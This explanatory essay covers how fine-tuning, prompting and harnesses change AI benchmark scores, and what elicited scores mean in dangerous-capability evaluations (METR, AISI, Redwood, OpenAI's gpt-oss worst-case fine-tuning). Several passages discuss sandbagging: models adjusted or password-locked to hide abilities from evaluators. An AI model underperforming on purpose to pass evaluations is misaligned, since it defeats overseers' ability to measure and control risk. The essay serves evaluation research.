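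Wang and Heckel trained models on the test questions, but they also trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, which suggests that training on the test questions does not invalidate the result. Supervised practice was less reliable. On MATH500, a smaller model's score varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used.

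Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task, and that the models differ little in reasoning ability. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the shared practice was RL on mathematics problems and may have improved the original model's reasoning. But the practice used only one correct answer, so it can't have taught the model much mathematics. The result is therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned versions' gains came mostly from eliciting abilities the original model already had.

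DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on solutions from a much stronger model, was an exception. It still scored higher than the other models after they had all received the same additional training. Wang and Heckel suggest that training on a strong model's solutions can produce lasting improvements in reasoning, which fits Li and Liu's account of demonstrations.

### One model in two harnesses

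The same model can also get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported results for OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses. The figures are percentages, listed by how much reasoning the model was set to do.

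| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

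OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with it.

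The effect may also explain why Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning than with none. A model with no private reasoning might put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not say whether this happened.

The model has the same weights in both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% can't come from a stronger underlying ability. The adapter is a reasonable aid by the dictionary test from the first section, because it gives the model a memory without telling it anything about the games. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind. The 62.7% measures a somewhat harder task, in which the model must also decide what to write down for later.

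OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so they have learned to rely on it, much as the SWE-agent checkpoints relied on their scaffold. The Standard harness removes that reasoning. An adapter that preserves it should help with other long tasks and make little difference to a single short question, but the ARC-AGI-3 results can't confirm that.

Comparisons between models also need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a 55-point gain that the harness can't explain.

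### Whether training for tests produces narrow models

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that developers train their models too much with tests in mind (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). Pre-training uses nearly all available text, but for reinforcement learning a company has to choose what to train on. Sutskever suspects that developers take inspiration from benchmarks, often without meaning to, because they want good scores at release. If models also generalise poorly, this would explain why they do so well on tests but have had less economic impact than one would expect from their scores.

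Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are more like the first student. His example is a model that introduces a new bug while fixing an existing one, then brings back the original bug while fixing the new one.

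The premise about training is plausible. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. But developers could buy these environments even if skills transferred well, because direct training is faster.

Some results from 2026 support Sutskever. The Django checkpoints improved a lot on the benchmark their developers targeted, but little or not at all on similar work. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that much of the reported progress in mathematical reasoning came from practice that the original model could quickly catch up on. But both studies used fairly small models, and neither compared models with people.

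Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against Sutskever's 2025 claim that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". People can solve every game in the benchmark, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If it generalised that much worse than people, it should have needed far more experience with each game. The RL experiments also include cases of broad transfer, such as a small OLMo model that solved more hard mathematics problems after training only on puzzles.

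Sutskever could reply that OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize doesn't describe the training data, so outsiders can't rule this out. Even then, Astra would have generalised to games it had not seen, which the first student's memorised techniques would not fully explain. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A model could be very good at them and still be bad at maintaining a large program for a year.

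Epoch AI proposes testing the wider question with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether its scores follow the common factor. But nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks where the best models do badly also get more attention, which could make generalisation look worse than it is. A developer could run a cleaner test by training two copies of a model on the same broad mixture, but leaving one subject out of the second copy's data. It could then measure how much of the first copy's gain in that subject the second copy also achieves.

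## What a fine-tuned or prompted score says in a capability evaluation

An evaluator judging whether a finished model is dangerous has the model, a set of test tasks and usually little time, and can't train a second copy on different data. They have to decide how much to fine-tune and prompt the model before recording a score, then work out what the score means for tasks they didn't test.

### Why evaluators don't test a model as it comes

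A model tested with no extra effort may score far below what a determined user could get from it. METR (2024), an organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own, points out in its elicitation guidelines that people who steal a model, work for its developer or download its weights can fine-tune it. Even if nobody outside the company can fine-tune it, users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools, and an evaluator can't be sure what they will find. METR also considers whether a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the evaluation tasks while keeping most of the ability. This is less likely to succeed if evaluators try to raise the score.

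The difference can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, mentions a cybersecurity benchmark on which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other changes raised performance by up to 20 times.

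Some low scores reflect a model's refusal to answer rather than a lack of ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The released version scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer them. That zero is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove the refusals.

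### From a test score to a risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a safer proxy task to stand in for the dangerous activity, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from that performance to the risk. The aim is to set an upper bound on how dangerous the model will be in actual use.

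Suppose the measure of risk is the number of company networks a criminal gang could break into each year with the model's help. The proxy task might be a set of hacking exercises on practice machines. Even if this measure is good, each of the other steps can make the result narrower than it looks.

The proxy may require different skills from the real activity. Shah and colleagues note that evaluators often can't test the real activity for ethical or cost reasons. In their example, evaluators can't test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can give the model a multiple-choice test on part of the process. A model could do well on such a test and still be little help to someone in a laboratory. A proxy can also be too general. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that its tasks are not closely tied to particular threats and measure something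 more like the ability to do professional engineering and research without help.

At the elicitation step, Redwood Research wants a bound on the model's performance on the proxy task "and similar tasks". Applying the bound to similar tasks assumes that tuning for one task also brings out the model's best performance on its neighbours. In the Django experiments, a model that gained nine points on program repair lost three on completing methods, so this assumption may not hold.

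Extrapolation is difficult because fine-tuning can change what a score means. Suppose that people who can solve half of the hacking exercises can usually break into a small company's network. They probably learned a lot about networks before they could solve the exercises. A model trained on thousands of similar exercises may have learned little else, so we can't assume that it could break into the same network if it also solves half.

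A low score can be more informative if the proxy contains only the easier parts of the dangerous activity. A model that fails at those parts after a serious attempt at elicitation is unlikely to manage the whole activity. Wallace and colleagues, for example, treat poor results on their hacking tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for a cyberattack, but don't treat good results as proof that it has reached a dangerous level.

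### Too little elicitation or too much teaching

A score understates what a model can do if the evaluator does too little elicitation, and the developer may then release a dangerous model. But if the evaluator trains the model on items very similar to those in the test, the model may learn to do well only on that test, so its score overstates its ability at other tasks. A developer might then restrict a fairly harmless model, or a forecaster might overestimate how fast AI is improving.

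Fine-tuning a model to avoid underestimating its capabilities makes it more likely that evaluators will overestimate what it could do before. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model could behave harmfully only when a prompt mentions the year 2024. A model could easily learn this from training examples, and even GPT-2, a model from 2019, probably could. Success after such training would be little evidence of what the model could do beforehand.

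The evaluator could make the training tasks less like the test tasks, so that training is less likely to teach the answers. But if the model underperforms only on tasks like those in the test, training on other tasks may not correct it. A random split doesn't solve this when there are few tasks. If ten tasks are split evenly between training and testing, and the model underperforms on just one, there is a 50% chance that the task won't be in the training set.

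This problem is less serious if elicitation transfers between tasks. In the password-lock experiments, training in one subject usually restored performance in others, so an evaluator could have trained on tasks quite different from the test tasks and still recovered most of the model's ability. But Roger and Greenblatt thought those results might overstate transfer in a model that deliberately hid only some of its abilities.

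To judge whether fine-tuning taught a model the test or brought out an ability it already had, an evaluator can train separate copies of the model on tasks that vary in how closely they resemble the test. If training on dissimilar tasks raises the test score sharply, it probably brought out an existing ability, because those tasks contained little that could teach the test. If only very similar tasks help, the model may have learned the test, or it may have had a hidden ability that only similar tasks could bring out, and the evaluator needs other evidence to tell which.

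Fine-tuning can also produce a lower score than good prompting. Redwood Research points out that training on human demonstrations may teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to imitate those people might have done worse. METR therefore recommends using whichever version of a model performs best.

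### One model with three scores

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model finds security flaws in small web applications. All the test applications come from one template, an online shop in which only the names, the layout and the position of the flaw change. With a good prompt, the model finds the flaw in 20% of them. After fine-tuning on 2,000 other shops from the same template, it finds the flaw in 55%. The fine-tuned model is then tested on applications from a new template, a file-sharing service, and finds the flaw in 24%.

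The 55% is the relevant score for judging whether someone could tune the model to do this task. It doesn't matter whether fine-tuning taught the model the skill or elicited what it already knew, because the user would end up with the same working model. Even 55% may be too low as an estimate of what tuning could achieve, since another team might have better data or a better training method.

The 24% is the better guide to whether the model can find security flaws in general, though it comes from only one new template. The evaluator would also need the original model's score on file-sharing services. If that was 20%, fine-tuning added four points, which could easily be chance, because with 200 applications in each test, each score has a standard error of about three points. The 24% isn't an upper limit for file-sharing services, because someone could fine-tune the model on those as well.

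We can't tell from these numbers whether the fine-tuning taught the model to find flaws in shops or brought out an ability it already had. Three further checks would help. The table shows possible results, as percentages of flaws found, for three models that all went from 20% to 55%.

| | Learned the template | Had a narrow ability | Had a broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, good prompt only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
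| Shops, after 8 training examples | 22 | 51 | 51 |
| Shops, after 2,000 examples | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shops, a weaker model after 2,000 examples | 49 | 9 | 9 |
| File-sharing services, after 2,000 examples | 24 | 24 | 47 |

The model with a narrow ability could already find flaws in shops but was bad at finding them elsewhere. It scored 24% on the new template, the same as the model that learned from the training data. A failure to transfer is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning taught the model to pass the test.

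#### The number of examples

If eight examples raise the score almost as much as 2,000, the model probably had most of the ability beforehand. Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure this in bits. Before a model trains on an example, it gives the correct answer some probability. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 costs 8 bits, so surprising answers cost more. Their measure, the excess description length, is

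EDL = (total cost of the n training answers, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

EDL estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed from the data. Suppose that in two fine-tuning runs with 100 examples each, the first answer takes 8 bits to encode and a new answer takes 1 bit after training. In one run, the figure falls to 1 bit after a single example, so the total is 8 + 99 = 107 bits. The trained model would need 100 bits for the same 100 answers, and subtracting these gives an EDL of 7 bits. In the other run, the figure falls steadily from 8 bits to 1 over the 100 examples, so the total is 450 bits and the EDL is 350. Both models start and finish at the same level, but the second needed fifty times as much information.

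This is evidence of elicitation, not proof. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a simple rule, so a model could also learn something new very quickly. No universal number of examples separates eliciting an ability from teaching one. The password-locked models needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover on multiple-choice questions, even though the researchers knew the ability was there. The formula also uses new answers of the same kind as the training data, so an evaluator can't learn from it whether a gain will reach file-sharing services.

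#### A weaker model as a control

The evaluator can also fine-tune a weaker model on the same data. If a model that is bad at security rises to 49%, the data must be enough to teach most of the test. If it stays at 9%, the stronger model must have already had some knowledge or skill that the weaker one lacked.

A model that gains more from fine-tuning than a control model does not necessarily have a hidden ability to find flaws, because a stronger model may learn new skills faster. Using a control close in size and design would make that explanation less likely. The comparison of Pythia-1B with the password-locked mathematics model was weaker because the two differed in size and earlier training.

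#### Task families kept out of training

An evaluator who wants to measure broad ability should keep entire families of tasks out of the training data, and choose them before seeing any results. New shops built from the template used in training do not count as a separate family. The choice of held-out tasks can change the conclusion. For example, the model that Kong and colleagues trained on textbook proofs gained about 30 points on an unfamiliar subject but only about two on benchmarks with different kinds of work.

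Testing on several families is much safer than testing on one. If the model scores 47% on file-sharing services but 20% on everything else, those services probably share a feature with the shops, such as the same login code.

### How evaluators work in practice

METR's guidelines deal with this problem by sorting a model's failures. Evaluators first improve the model's prompts, training and scaffold on a development set, then score the model on a separate test set.

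METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and the same easy fix would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, bugs that cut off the instructions, and failures to follow a simple format. Evaluators may fix these during the final test, or even count the attempt as a success. If a model instead reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, evaluators should try to correct the weakness on the development set but leave any remaining errors in the test score.

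Other fixes help on some tasks and hurt on others. Checking its work helps an agent avoid mistakes, but an agent that checks every step may run out of time. METR calls these problems tradeoffs. Evaluators can fix them during the test, or treat them like real failures if a reasonable attempt on the development set hasn't solved them.

These categories depend on transfer, because a failure counts as spurious only if the fix works almost everywhere. When METR published the guidelines, it wrote that its recommendations were only informed guesses and that it had not confirmed that failures fall into these groups.

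METR also warns evaluators to suspect overfitting if the development score is much higher than the test score, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. It suggests comparing the agent with one less closely fitted to the development set. But comparing development and test scores would not have caught the problem in the example above if both sets had contained only shops, because the model would have scored about 55% on each.

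AISI's protocol is a checklist for experiments that compare ways of eliciting a model's abilities. Researchers set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a pilot study. They account for differences between training and test tasks, and check that test answers haven't leaked into the training data. They report methods that failed as well as those that worked.

AISI wants these standards partly because current methods often work poorly on other models and tasks. The prompting studies found the same problem. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best prompt for last year's model will also work best on a new one.

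#### How much effort is enough

Shah and colleagues say that evaluators should match the fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing that a motivated bad actor would use. They acknowledge that this doesn't give a clear stopping point, because there is always some way to improve the score. An evaluator could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but they think this would probably be too cautious and a poor use of resources. They leave open how much effort is appropriate.

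The answer also depends on the attacker, since AISI notes that attackers differ in expertise, skill at elicitation and access to computing power. Redwood Research suggests that a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be more capable than the lone terrorists it stands in for, but would not match everyone who works on open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore needs to consider much stronger attackers.

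Some attackers may also have better training data. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. It gives the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. A score from fine-tuning on public data would underestimate what that state could achieve.

Even honest evaluators may have trouble finding suitable training data. Wang and Heckel point out that the training data provided with MMLU mostly concerns reading comprehension, while the test measures knowledge of many subjects. For a task such as making clinical decisions, evaluators might have to pay medical experts to write training examples.

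Cost may be one reason developers don't always test fine-tuned versions of their models. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee writes that OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing versions fine-tuned for particular dangerous tasks. He found only limited evidence in its public reports that it had followed through.

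### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are a public example of such an evaluation. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the most harm an attacker could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing and knew how to run reinforcement learning (RL), but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They used RL to stop the model refusing dangerous requests, then tried to improve its abilities in biology and hacking.

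For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The training set contained challenges for high-school and college students and some of unrated difficulty. They used a separate benchmark to help decide when to stop training. They then tested the trained model on professional challenges kept out of training, and on five simulated networks that required longer attacks.

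The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a stronger OpenAI model at the time. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of using more attempts each added at most four percentage points, which would not have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with hacking. gpt-oss managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers were not surprised that training on hacking made little difference, because the model had already received extensive training as an agent.

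The experiment required gains on easier challenges to transfer to harder ones. The paper gives no scores for the trained model on high-school or college challenges, because those were in its training data, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned little even at those levels or improved there without improving on professional challenges. Testing the model on new challenges of the same difficulty as the training set would have shown which was the case.

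The biology scores rose more. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to training with a web browser, although they think the model's biological ability increased too. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of their own four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

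Much of the biology gain therefore came from getting the model to answer and giving it better access to information. Neither change was likely to help much with hacking, since gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks and web browsing rarely helped it solve them. As the two results show, "fine-tuning" can cover several changes with very different effects.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either area. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and missed some skills, and that a better scaffold might have raised the scores. Their conclusion also applies to only one model from 2025, so we can't infer from it how much a similar effort would improve a current model.

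### Rankings and published scores

Elicitation can also change which model looks best. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models from 2024 with a standard prompt, then ranked them again after tuning the prompt separately for each model. They withheld the models' names for confidentiality.

When the program changed only the instructions, Kendall's τ between the two rankings averaged 0.23 over eight tasks. Ignoring ties, about 62% of model pairs stayed in the same order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. The ranking barely changed on a task of sorting requests to a digital assistant (τ = 0.95), but most pairs switched order on a task of answering customers' questions about products (τ = −0.40). When the program could also add worked examples, τ averaged 0.36 over three tasks.

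On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters replaced a commercial model in first place after either kind of tuning. The more likely explanation is that the models had similar scores and the standard prompt suited some of them better than others, not that a better prompt made the open model the best of the five at mathematics.

Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the prompt tuning, so chance may account for some of the changes in rank. They also tested no reasoning models. Even so, they make a reasonable case that a company choosing a model for one job should tune the prompt for each candidate first. The resulting ranking shows which model does that job best with a good prompt, but it is weak evidence of which would be best at other work.

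Academic papers often leave out the information readers need to make this distinction. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched the literature from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

Only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the test, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than particular models. A finding that one model failed with one prompt can then become a claim that AI can't do the task.

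Gringras and Salahshoor also report that the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best available one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But they had to estimate most of the test dates, and in the 746 papers that stated the date and had a score for the model, the median gap was 3.52 points. They did not rerun the evaluations, so we don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model or more elicitation.

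### Allowing for later improvements

An evaluator also has to allow for methods not yet invented. A new scaffold can make a released model more dangerous without changing its weights. Shah and colleagues point out that if the scaffold works through the ordinary interface, users could gain abilities that no one had tested.

Developers can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Shah and colleagues in 2025 described setting a safety buffer, either in months or in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods. When a model comes within the buffer, developers start preparing stronger safeguards. The *Safety case template* similarly recommends conservative thresholds in case attackers have better data.

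A buffer is useful only if it is larger than the improvement that elicitation can produce. In the online shops example, a developer might set the danger level at 50% and consider a prompted score of 20% safe, but fine-tuning would take the model past 50%.

Developers can also repeat the evaluation as methods improve. Redwood Research recommends this for models that remain on a company's secure servers, where the company can still respond to a bad result. Repeating the evaluation works less well for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't take back every copy.

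Fine-tuning may also help forecast some improvements. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models that can't yet do a task from a few examples in a prompt, and using the results to predict when more capable models will succeed. The experiments used models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. AISI also thinks elicitation could be a cheap way to forecast what later models will do, but describes this as an area of continuing interest rather than an established method.

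The companies' published safety frameworks contain few detailed commitments to do this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and that companies should update their safeguards when scaffolds improve.

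The median score was 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every point in that category would have scored only 39%. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may have done more in practice. Stelling and colleagues also chose demanding standards from much older industries.

### Whether a test of one dangerous task needs transfer

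A safety evaluator might reply that transfer doesn't matter if the concern is one dangerous task, because they can fine-tune the model on that task and test it. An attacker can teach a model new skills as well as elicit old ones, so it makes no difference why the score rose. If the result overstates the model's general ability, the developer will only be more careful than necessary.

This is right when the tuned model does well on the task that causes concern. If a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that someone could tune to find half the flaws in these shops, the 55% score means this model needs them, regardless of its 24% score on file-sharing services.

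But suppose the tuned model had found only 30% of the flaws, and the developer wanted to conclude that nobody could use it to break into real shops. An attacker would fine-tune it on real shops, not on the evaluator's exercises. The 30% score alone doesn't show how the two tasks are related, so the developer also needs a reason to think that a model that does badly on the exercises after fine-tuning on them would do badly on real shops after fine-tuning on those.

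The reply works best when evaluators can use the dangerous task itself, which they often can't do for the worst harms. In the gpt-oss tests, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on student challenges, tested it on professional ones and simulated networks, and used the results to judge the danger of real attacks. They acknowledge that even the simulated networks were less complex than those of real companies.

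Suppose a developer is worried about a hundred dangerous tasks but has time to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each of only ten. If gains are narrow, low scores on those ten are weak evidence of what fine-tuning could achieve on the other ninety, though an attacker might have to train the model separately for each. If gains are broad, training on one task could make the model dangerous at many others, including some the attacker never chose. The developer can get some idea of which is more likely by testing each fine-tuned copy on the other nine of those ten tasks.
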